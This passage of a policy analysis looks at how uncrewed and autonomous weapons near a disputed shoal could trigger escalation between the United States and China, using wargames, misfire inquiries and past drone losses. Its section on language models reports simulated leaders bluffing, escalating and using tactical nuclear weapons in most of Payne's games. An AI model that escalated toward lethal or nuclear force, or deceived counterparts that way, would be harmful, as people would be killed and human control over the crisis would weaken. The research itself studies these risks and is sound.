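Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets that caused some casualties. When the fleets withdrew, China declared victory. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

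RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves shows misunderstanding more clearly than speed. Software chose a blockade that the other side could not interpret. China probably regarded attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk, but the attacks brought American and Japanese submarine hunters into the fight. The escalation was inadvertent rather than accidental, because the allies then sank the submarine deliberately and China fired its missiles deliberately.

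This can be reconciled with remote-controlled restraint, even though the destruction of machines led to a battle. Japan and the United States did not kill anyone after losing the cargo ship, but only after losing aircraft as well, while China was threatening Japan's shipping. This resembles Lin-Greenberg's warning about repeated losses. The largest jump also came after the first deaths, as it did in Lin-Greenberg's games.

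The two studies differ mainly in what the machines were doing. The loss of an uncrewed aircraft to enemy fire gives its owner less reason to retaliate than the loss of a crewed one. Software that chooses attacks can create reasons to retaliate, because opponents may misread its actions and the attacks may hit people. A navy that sent out uncrewed boats and let software choose their targets could produce both effects at once.

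According to RAND, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when software makes the decisions and people are in the line of fire. By that reasoning, an uncrewed patrol boat whose operator controls its weapons is less likely to cause escalation than an automatic gun facing a crewed destroyer. But the safer arrangement put the United States and Japan at a military disadvantage in RAND's wargame, where they spent much of the time reacting to China's moves. If officers concluded from this that they should delegate more decisions to software, they would make the next crisis more dangerous.

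Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The logic is similar to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, so that the other driver has to swerve. In Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) recounts how Horowitz applied this logic to the Cuban missile crisis. If Kennedy had programmed American ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade line, Khrushchev might have found the threat more credible, but Kennedy would have had to trust the system not to make a mistake.

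*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. In RAND's game, China held back after Japan and the United States switched their missile defences to automatic, but it is less clear that the switch deterred it, since China may never have meant to attack the exercise. The switch was also risky because, with no person deciding whether to fire, the defences might have shot at a Chinese aircraft that strayed too close.

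RAND calls the study exploratory, and different players might have handled the same crisis differently. The game is good evidence that experienced people can stumble into this kind of escalation, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would.

### A misfire that kills Chinese fishermen

Researchers at Stanford designed a game that is closer to the case in which the patrol boat kills sailors. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and put them in 48 teams, which played senior US officials during a crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, boats from China's maritime militia crowd an American carrier group and fire on a helicopter, and the American crews struggle to keep up. The Navy has a new AI system that links the defences of all its ships. It can fire by itself or wait for a person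 to approve each shot.

The teams had to advise the president on whether to use the system and when the ships could open fire. The researchers told some teams that the system had judged threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither the accuracy nor the training had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended.

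If that result is right, it is worrying, because the difference in accuracy is large. The scenario mentions hundreds of incidents over three days. A system that judged 300 of them would make 3 to 15 mistakes at the higher accuracy and 45 to 90 at the lower. However, an experiment with 48 teams could easily miss a moderate effect, and some players may not have believed the test figures.

In the second half of the game, an American destroyer linked to the system opens fire on the militia boats and causes many Chinese casualties. The teams learn that the weapon did not perform as intended. Chinese social media users treat the dead fishermen as heroes and call for punishment. In one version, Beijing expresses outrage but calls for calm, and its boats pull back. In the other, Xi has said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and China claims control of the surrounding sea and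 airspace.

This difference affected the teams' responses. As the history of earlier incidents would suggest, what the teams thought China wanted seems to have shaped their plans, even though the cause of the deaths was the same.

The Hoover Institution has also run a version with the roles reversed, in which Keating played a Chinese general in the fall of 2025. China's AI system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group required a person to approve each shot, but the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans. Every group kept the requirement for human approval, however dangerous the crisis became.

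The players' caution supports Horowitz's argument that leaders dislike giving up control. It is weaker evidence of how a real captain would act, because the players would not die if a slower system let a missile through. In Keating's game, requiring a human in the loop did not prevent the deaths, which suggests that relying on this safeguard is risky. But the designers wrote the malfunction into the story, so the game does not show how often the safeguard would fail.

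The same is true of the Stanford experiment, in which the president used the AI system whatever the teams had advised and the misfire happened every time. Both games start from an accident and test how people respond to it.

In both, the players also represented the side whose weapon had killed people. That side has good reasons to explain, apologise and ease tensions. The government whose people were killed has the harder decision, because it must judge whether the malfunction was real. The scripts supplied that government's reaction, so the players never had to make that decision.

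Leys's suggestion that leaders could avoid a war by blaming a machine is plausible, but these games did not test it. Lin-Greenberg's method could be adapted to do so. Several teams could lose the same number of sailors in the same attack, with half told that a captain ordered it and half that software fired by itself. Another version could leave the teams unsure which was true, as Beijing probably would be. Including Chinese participants would make the results more useful.

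### Language models in the role of leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players in wargames with large language models. The US military first tried computer players much earlier, and Lamparth and colleagues note that the play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons. An early study of language models, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that several of them also tended to escalate and to fall into arms races.

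Lamparth and colleagues gave their US–China crisis to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked each to simulate teams of officials. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated officials rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices.

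GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels. It fired more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Yet compared with the human teams, simulated teams from all three models more strongly favoured holding fire unless fired upon.

Payne cites this experiment as evidence that language models are significantly more aggressive than people, but the results seem more mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they simulated a longer discussion, which brought them closer to the human teams. In the second half of the game, the measure also counts almost everything except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. Lamparth and colleagues themselves call the classification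 subjective.

These findings are mainly of historical interest, because AI companies have since released several generations of models. Payne, of King's College London, had somewhat newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match it. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

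Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the action and could not tell that it was unintended. Beijing would be in the same position after a misfire near the shoal.

Across the games, the models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. One model was fairly passive in games without a time limit but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost by a deadline. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that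 large nuclear attacks were rare, but that at least one side used smaller, tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a very different result in a small test. Models playing two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute found ways out of a crisis, and did so again after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers ordered that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

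The explanation may therefore be the goal the researchers set rather than a general tendency of the models. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's, their models could also describe any move instead of picking from a list. They say they cannot tell which change mattered. Another possible explanation, which they attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that the writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from contains far more about threats than about compromise. A few hundred runs with one model could help separate these explanations.

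Running the same model many times does not remove its biases, and some of its moves may reflect memorized history more than strategy. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A model trained on many accounts of past crises could be similarly predictable in a simulation that resembles one, but less predictable in a clash between uncrewed boats, which has few precedents.

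A cautious model is not always safer, because restraint can fail to deter an attack. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis in which people led one US National Security Council and AI led another. The human council decided not to use force to defend two small groups of islands, but it sent ships to escort other vessels through China's blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down. When China faced the AI council, which was more measured, it invaded Taiwan. This is only one comparison, and the people playing China could easily account for the different outcomes.

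The main objection to using any of these simulations here is that a language model playing a president has little in common with the software on a patrol boat. The boat's software might misclassify a fishing vessel as a threat for reasons unrelated to credibility or national honour. Better behaviour by a language model in a nuclear wargame would not correct that error. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that studies like King's College London's are hypothetical, and that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch.

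This objection is right about the weapon and about nuclear launch, but it doesn't address the advice that officers may receive after an incident. The US military has already used language models in a bombing campaign, and Keating reports that the general commanding US forces in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI to make a growing share of decisions. If the boat sank a Chinese vessel, officers might use a model to help them decide how the United States should explain the sinking and which ships should move, and to predict what China was likely to do. The model's advice could depend heavily on whether it was told to win the confrontation or to end it. Keating notes that researchers have also prompted models to offer less escalatory options.

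An AI system that manages a battle could create danger even if it has no bias towards war. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar, described one scenario to Keating in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a long-range conventional missile, but the launch fails. The AI system assigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast because that is the most efficient replacement. China would then have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the missile was nuclear. This could happen even if the software worked well and a person approved every shot.

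## Errors made by automated weapons in service

Outside wargames, the best evidence on how often weapons attack the wrong target comes from official inquiries into a handful of mistaken attacks. Nearly all were by the United States and its allies, which publish more about their errors than China does. None of these weapons was roaming an area in search of targets, so the inquiries are only indirect evidence about an armed patrol boat near the shoal. They are more useful for showing what causes mistakes, which is often the way people and equipment exchange information.

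### The airliner that looked like a fighter

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighter jets also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes had Aegis, a system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately. The misidentification began with identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio challenge and reads the reply from an aircraft's transponder. An operator pointed the challenge at Bandar Abbas, but the area it covered did not follow the airliner unless somebody moved it by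 hand. The operator probably received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and then announced that the airliner was an F-14.

A sailor then looked for the flight in the civilian timetable and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. In the last half-minute, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed the report on without checking it. Medical experts suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the sailor to disregard data that didn't fit.

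Captain Will Rogers, not the Aegis system, made the decision to fire, so there was a human in the loop. He decided seven minutes and five seconds after the aircraft was first detected, but he had learned of it only about four minutes before firing and had less than a minute for the final choice. He was also directing a gun battle at the time, and one of the ship's guns had jammed.

Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, in which case a program that read the altitude directly from the radar might have spared the airliner. Admiral William Crowe doubted this, because the aircraft had not answered warnings and was still approaching. If he was right, a program with the same orders would probably have fired too. Crews also had local instructions to label every aircraft coming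 from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist had that rule changed, but a programmer could easily write a similar one into a patrol boat's software.

### Patriot crews who trusted the software

Patriot, the US Army's missile defence system, had more autonomy in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than Aegis had on the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when crews would have little time to think.

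In two incidents, Patriot batteries classified allied aircraft as incoming missiles and fired on them, killing three aircrew. Two of the dead were in a British Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules.

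The Defense Science Board found problems beyond the single transponder. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had already performed badly in many exercises, and poor communications could leave a battery's crew knowing little about what other radars were detecting. The board's public summary does not state how long the crews had to intervene, and the full report is classified. But the board mainly recommended more operator involvement and control for Patriot, which suggests that crews had been supervising the system without checking it enough.

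Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights. Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, however, so friendly aircraft were two of the eleven targets in the board's account, or 18 percent. That share was high even though mistakes were very rare, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

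### Two missiles at American jets

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile missed the other jet by about 30 metres. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The cruiser had a later version of Aegis, but some of its equipment for identifying the jets was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of IFF and of Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF wasn't working. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* adds that at least one operator had received a friendly reply from the first jet. The crew then shut down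 part of the ship's radar so that a helicopter could land. When the radar detected the jet again, the crew labelled the jet an incoming missile.

The Navy put more weight on human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the faulty equipment. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Task & Purpose reported that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

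A human was in the loop here too, and other people could have intervened after the first launch. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Several trained people were in the room, and the aircraft belonged to their own side. A lone operator in San Diego who saw a boat fire at a Chinese ship might well take as long to react.

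### Drone boats that moved by themselves

The most recent evidence comes from tests of unarmed boats. In June 2025, crews at a California harbour were towing self-driving boats out to sea when an operator on the dock mistakenly sent one of them a command that released its safety lock. The boat switched to autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It lurched ahead, swung from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water.

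The captain could not take control of the drone, which then turned back towards the captain. The captain of another towboat steered between them. The episode lasted three minutes, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Nobody has explained why the drone turned around, but until then the software seems to have been following its rule in a situation its designers had not expected. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode.

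In a test the following month, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side and flew over its deck. Reuters reported in August 2025 that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another company.

An unarmed boat with a fault like these could ram a Chinese destroyer without having picked a target. The destroyer's captain could not tell whether the boat was obeying an operator, following a bad rule or doing neither. Tests are supposed to expose such faults, so two accidents are little evidence of how often boats in service will fail. The Navy has since used the same model in armed exercises. In July 2026, in its first live-fire exercise, the model took part in sinking an old warship off Hawaii. Military Times' *US Navy deploys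 GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that people either drive the boat or give it a target to follow by radar, so a person still chooses the target.

### Why the error rates don't carry over to Asian waters

The share of an automated weapon's shots that are mistakes depends heavily on how many real attackers are present, so an error rate from Iraq or the Red Sea can't be applied directly to the shoal. Suppose a weapon near the shoal correctly ignores 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless vessels. In a war, it might fire hundreds of shots at real enemies for each one it fires at a harmless vessel, but in peacetime there may be no attackers, in which case every shot it fires is a mistake.

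IFF would also help less. When it works, it stops American weapons from hitting American and allied aircraft, but it can't show that a Chinese helicopter is harmless, because the helicopter would not send a friendly code. Software near the shoal would have to infer intentions from speed, course and appearance. It would have far more chances to make a mistake there than in open ocean because of the fishing boats, militia vessels, coastguard cutters and airliners.

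Other differences make peacetime safer. The crews in the Gulf, Iraq and the Red Sea expected attacks, often with good reason. A crew on an ordinary patrol has much less reason to fire quickly, and its commanders can forbid firing unless something hits the ship. Steven Wills, a former naval officer, told Texas Public Radio's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) that accidental shootdowns are rare and that the Vincennes was responsible for the last one, 36 years earlier. That record suggests the risk is low in quiet years, but an average over 36 mostly peaceful years probably understates the risk in a crisis. Both cruisers were in combat zones when they fired, and the Gettysburg had been in the Red Sea for only about a week.

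The war in Ukraine provides little evidence of how often autonomous weapons would misidentify targets. Drones there have to work under heavy jamming, and some carry software that keeps following a target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. If the pilot has already picked the target, the hit rate mainly measures whether the drone can reach it. A drone with a high hit rate could still be poor at telling a militia boat from a fishing boat. The weaker image recognition that Steckler found on small drones is a reason for caution, but it can't be converted into a number of wrongful attacks. The 2 percent incident rate in the earlier illustration therefore remains a guess.

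### The same fault in a hundred boats

Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found the kind of software fault that worries Scharre, one shared by many systems. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around that time, but the Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. A shared fault doesn't always cause the same accident, and on other ships, better-prepared crews or working backup equipment may have made up for it. A hundred identical uncrewed boats would have less of this variety to protect them.

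Suppose 100 boats patrol every day, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of firing by mistake. If the errors are independent, there will be about one mistaken shot every ten days, and two or more on the same day about once every 200 days. If all the errors instead come from one shared fault, the average number of mistaken shots is the same, but all 100 boats fire on one day in 1,000 and none fire by mistake on the other days.

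Washington could plausibly explain one stray shot from an autonomous boat as an accident, but a hundred shots in the same hour, caused by a fault the boats share, would look to Beijing like a deliberate attack. Testing may also miss such a fault, because it can stay hidden through years of uneventful patrols until the boats meet some unusual condition together, such as a new kind of jamming.

People repeat mistakes too. On March 2, 2026, during an Iranian drone attack on Kuwait, one Kuwaiti pilot mistook three American F-15s for enemies and shot them down, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). All six aircrew survived. But the damage from one pilot's error is limited by the number of missiles the aircraft carries. One advantage of software is that engineers who find a fault can correct it on every boat,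 while a navy has to keep training new sailors to avoid the same mistake.

### Whether software would do better than a tired crew

A machine might not have made many of the errors in these cases. Software does not shout over the radio because it expects an attack, as the sailor on the Vincennes reportedly did. It also does not get tired, and fatigue may have played a role on the Gettysburg, according to Business Insider. In October 1992, during a NATO exercise, the crew of the American carrier USS Saratoga mistakenly launched two missiles at a Turkish ship. The missiles hit its bridge 17 seconds later and killed five people, including the captain, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*.

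During the war with Iran, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had wrongly targeted it. The full investigation is still under way, and the command has not said whether a person, a sensor or both were at fault. An American official told CNN that near misses of this kind had been "common" in the strait because aircraft have to fly close to Iranian drones and missiles to stop them, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*.

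This is a good argument for giving crews better software, but a weaker one for removing them. People made most of the recent decisions to fire, so they made most of the recorded mistakes. Software relying on the Gettysburg's faulty IFF would also have lacked the reply that marked the jets as friendly. Inquiries usually begin after somebody has fired, so they miss most of the occasions when a person saw an alarming contact and decided to wait. The third jet that the Gettysburg targeted may be one of the few such cases on public record.

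Accident totals also can't show whether crewed or uncrewed craft are safer. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*, reported a ten-year high in the Navy's most serious accidents with ships and aircraft. This shows that crewed operations are far from safe, but a fair comparison would need the number of accidents per hour or per encounter for crewed and uncrewed craft doing similar work.

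A better test would give crews and software the same recorded sensor data from real encounters, including faults and jamming, and count how often each would have fired wrongly. It would also count how often each would have failed to stop a real attack, because a weapon that never fires makes no mistaken shots. Some recordings should come from the South China Sea, and some trials should pair people with software, since navies would probably use it that way.

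To be 95 percent confident that software fires wrongly in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, a navy would need about 30,000 independent test encounters without an error. At the 500 encounters a year in the earlier illustration, collecting them at sea would take 60 years. Simulation could be much faster, but it would leave out whatever its designers had not thought to include, such as a drone boat still tied to its towboat.

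## What happened when uncrewed craft were seized, rammed or shot down

Governments have been losing uncrewed craft to their rivals since at least the 1960s. Their responses are the most direct evidence on the armed reply, the third link between an encounter and a war. In nearly all of these cases, someone attacked or seized the craft, so the cases are a fair guide to what might happen if the Chinese destroyer sank the American patrol boat near the shoal, but a poor guide to what might happen if the boat killed thirty sailors.

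### Losses between the United States and China

The best-known clash between American and Chinese forces since the Cold War involved crewed aircraft on both sides. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 spy plane off the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter of regret. Neither side fired. If the EP-3 had been a drone, China would have had no crew to hold, but the Chinese pilot would still have died.

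The two governments had handled drones more quietly. In November 1964 China shot down an American Firebee, a pilotless jet that took photographs, and held a ceremony to celebrate. TIME's *The Firebee* called the American reaction a classic "Who, me?" In February 1970 a beacon failed on a US Navy drone, which ran out of fuel and came down by parachute on Hainan. A Chinese air-defence unit claimed to have shot it down, but Chinese diplomats did not mention it at their next talks with the Americans. Declassified papers in Burr's *Reconnaissance Flights and Sino-American Relations* (2001) show that a State Department official advised against apologising if the Chinese raised the incident, because an apology could lead to explanations and then to demands that the flights stop.

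Both governments could avoid a dispute by keeping quiet, because there was no pilot to account for. They could sometimes do the same with crewed aircraft. China shot down at least five U-2 spy planes in the 1960s and 1970s, according to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News. Taiwanese airmen flew many of these missions for the CIA, so Washington had no captured American to explain.

In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines, about 500 yards from the US survey ship that had launched it. The Americans asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. Washington protested, and China returned the glider five days later. The incident is weak evidence of American restraint, because the survey ship had a mostly civilian crew and could hardly have fought a warship for the glider.

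The United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, after it had drifted across the country. China said it was a civilian airship and protested, but did not use force. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already postponed a visit to Beijing over the balloon and did not go until June. The incident therefore disrupted relations for longer than China held the EP-3's crew. When a lost craft has no crew, governments may avoid using force but still have a long dispute.

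The closest real equivalent to the encounter near the shoal happened on June 16, 2026. Seasats, a small Californian company, sailed one of its Lightfish drone boats close to a Chinese guided-missile destroyer about 105 kilometres northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon and filmed the ship. The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* reports that the company has had several such encounters over the years. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the situation.

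Nobody seems to have fired at the Lightfish, but this is weak evidence of Chinese restraint, because the boat is small and low and the destroyer's crew may not have noticed it. The approach could also have gone badly without the US Navy having any control over it. Seasats is a private firm, but it has won more than $100 million in US government contracts, and a Chinese captain might not see much difference between its boat and the Navy's. There appear to be no public reports of either country later seizing or shooting down the other's uncrewed craft.

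Encounters between crewed aircraft are far more common than those involving uncrewed craft. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Its next annual report, in December 2024, described a decline. None of the intercepts led to an exchange of fire, but the totals do not include a separate rate for drones.

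That rate will matter more in future. Zhang's *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines* (2026) reports a think tank's finding that the United States is relying more on drones to watch these waters. Li's *US presence in South China Sea noted* (2026) reports that a Beijing think tank counted more close-in US reconnaissance in 2025, even though tensions elsewhere had stretched US forces.

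### Losses with and without a crew

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) uses wargames, surveys and historical cases to argue that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar crewed operations. Two incidents in 2015 allow an unusually close comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a drone near the Syrian border. Officials believed the drone was Russian, but Russia did nothing. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and the pilot and a Russian marine who took part in the rescue died.

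Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* calls Turkey's shootdowns of a drone and then a crewed Russian jet "a grim A-B test", and notes that Russia launched air strikes in response to the second loss. Those strikes hit rebels inside Syria, and Russia did not attack Turkey. It imposed sanctions and moved long-range air-defence missiles to Syria, and the quarrel lasted until Turkey's president sent a letter of regret seven months later. The comparison is also imperfect because Russia denied that the drone was its own, which it could not have done with a jet whose pilot had died.

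Having a crew aboard can matter even if everyone survives. In February 2018 Syria shot down an Israeli F-16. Both crew members lived, but Israel then destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, according to Alnajar's review of Lin-Greenberg's book. The episode is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's earlier survey of military officers.

Whether an aircraft has a crew also affects the decision to shoot at it. Officers in another of the book's surveys were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made drone than a crewed attack jet that posed an equal threat. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonia's, they intercepted the jets without trying to shoot them down (Dizikes, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, 2025).

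In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a large and expensive surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then cancelled them shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. Instead, the United States imposed more sanctions and reportedly carried out a cyberattack. An Iranian commander later said Iran had chosen not to hit a crewed American patrol plane that was flying nearby.

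After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States planned a deadly strike in reply and came close to carrying it out. It seems to have held back because the drone had no crew, and the case is usually cited as proof that governments do not fight over drones. But a president who had not asked about casualties, or who had cared less about the answer, could have killed many Iranians over an uncrewed aircraft.

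The United States showed steadier restraint in March 2023, when two Russian fighters harassed an MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Washington protested, published the drone's video and kept flying in the region.

Governments have also held back after losing people. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. President Nixon did not order a strike. North Korea's deputy foreign minister had told the Soviet ambassador that his country would answer "total war with total war", according to *Lessons from Four North*, an article published by the CIA. In 1950 Soviet fighters shot down an American patrol plane with ten men aboard near Latvia, and that did not start a war either. The Naval History and Heritage Command's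 *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Cold War Aviation Incidents* lists it among several such losses.

Nixon's alternative had its own risks. According to Burr's documents, the United States halted its reconnaissance flights near China, then resumed them at least 50 miles from the coast instead of 20. The Pentagon also wanted fighter jets on alert in Taiwan in case of another incident, a precaution that drones would not have needed. State Department officials agreed reluctantly because the jets made a clash with Chinese aircraft more likely.

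These cases suggest that the wargames exaggerate how readily governments strike after losing people, perhaps because the fictional opponent in Lin-Greenberg's games could not retaliate. An American president would have to consider that China can retaliate, even if sailors had been killed.

### Strikes for a drone and strikes for a helicopter

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has tested American restraint much harder. By June 9 Iran had shot down about 30 Reapers, according to Gungor's *Trump says US 'must' respond after alleged Iranian attack on helicopter* (2026). Space War's *Trump says US 'must' respond after Iran downs Apache helicopter* reports that Washington confirmed the loss of two crewed aircraft to Iranian fire over the same period. Reapers are slow and fairly easy to hit, but the difference in losses also suggests that commanders sent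 them where they would not have sent people.

A ceasefire began on April 8. On the last weekend of May, Iran shot down an American MQ-1 drone, an older relative of the Reaper, and US aircraft bombed Iranian air defences, radar and drone control sites. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that governments don't retaliate when they lose drones. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), a statement by the US command for the Middle East, describes the strikes as a response to Iranian actions that "included" the shootdown. The aircraft also destroyed two attack drones that the command said were threatening ships, so the shootdown was not the only reason for the strikes.

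The Americans said the drone was over international waters, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, according to ABP Live's *US Strikes Iranian Radar, Drone Control Sites After MQ-1 Downing* (2026). Iran then launched a retaliatory attack, probably on Kuwait, which hosts a US Army headquarters. Associated Press' *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and Kuwait is hit* (2026) reports that the American and Iranian governments said they were still negotiating. The loss of a drone had contributed to an armed reply and then to a counterattack, but the fourth link, a failure to contain the fighting, did not follow.

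Just over a week later, an Iranian Shahed attack drone hit a crewed Apache helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz. The warhead did not explode. Both crew members survived, and an uncrewed American boat found them after about two hours in the water. Within a day, US forces struck Iranian air defences, drone control stations and radar sites, according to Brennan's *Iran live updates* (2026). They had struck almost the same kinds of target after the loss of the MQ-1.

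The response to the attack on the Apache was probably somewhat heavier. Trump promised a second day of strikes, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed 21 attacks on US bases (Noury, *‘They got very lucky,’ Trump says of downed Apache helicopter’s crew*, 2026). But the two governments formally extended their ceasefire later that month (CBS News, *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship*, 2026). The responses to losing a drone and losing a helicopter differed much less than they did in the wargames.

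The ceasefire may have survived because a warhead failed to go off, and the result might have been different if the crew had died. The week before, a reporter had asked Trump whether the killing of American troops would end the ceasefire, and he replied, "It would be a good reason" (NPR, *Trump confirms Iran shot down helicopter, says U.S. 'must' respond*, 2026).

The attack on the Apache is also one of the few recent cases in which a machine may have hit a rival's crew by mistake. US officials told CNN it was unclear whether the Shahed had targeted the helicopter or collided with it by accident. The United States began its strikes that same day. Iran did not accept responsibility and does not seem to have called the collision an accident, so it is unknown whether that explanation would have helped. Leys suggested that leaders could use a malfunction as a reason not to retaliate, but this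 looks less promising if they retaliate before anyone knows whether a malfunction occurred.

### Deadly force to protect a drone boat

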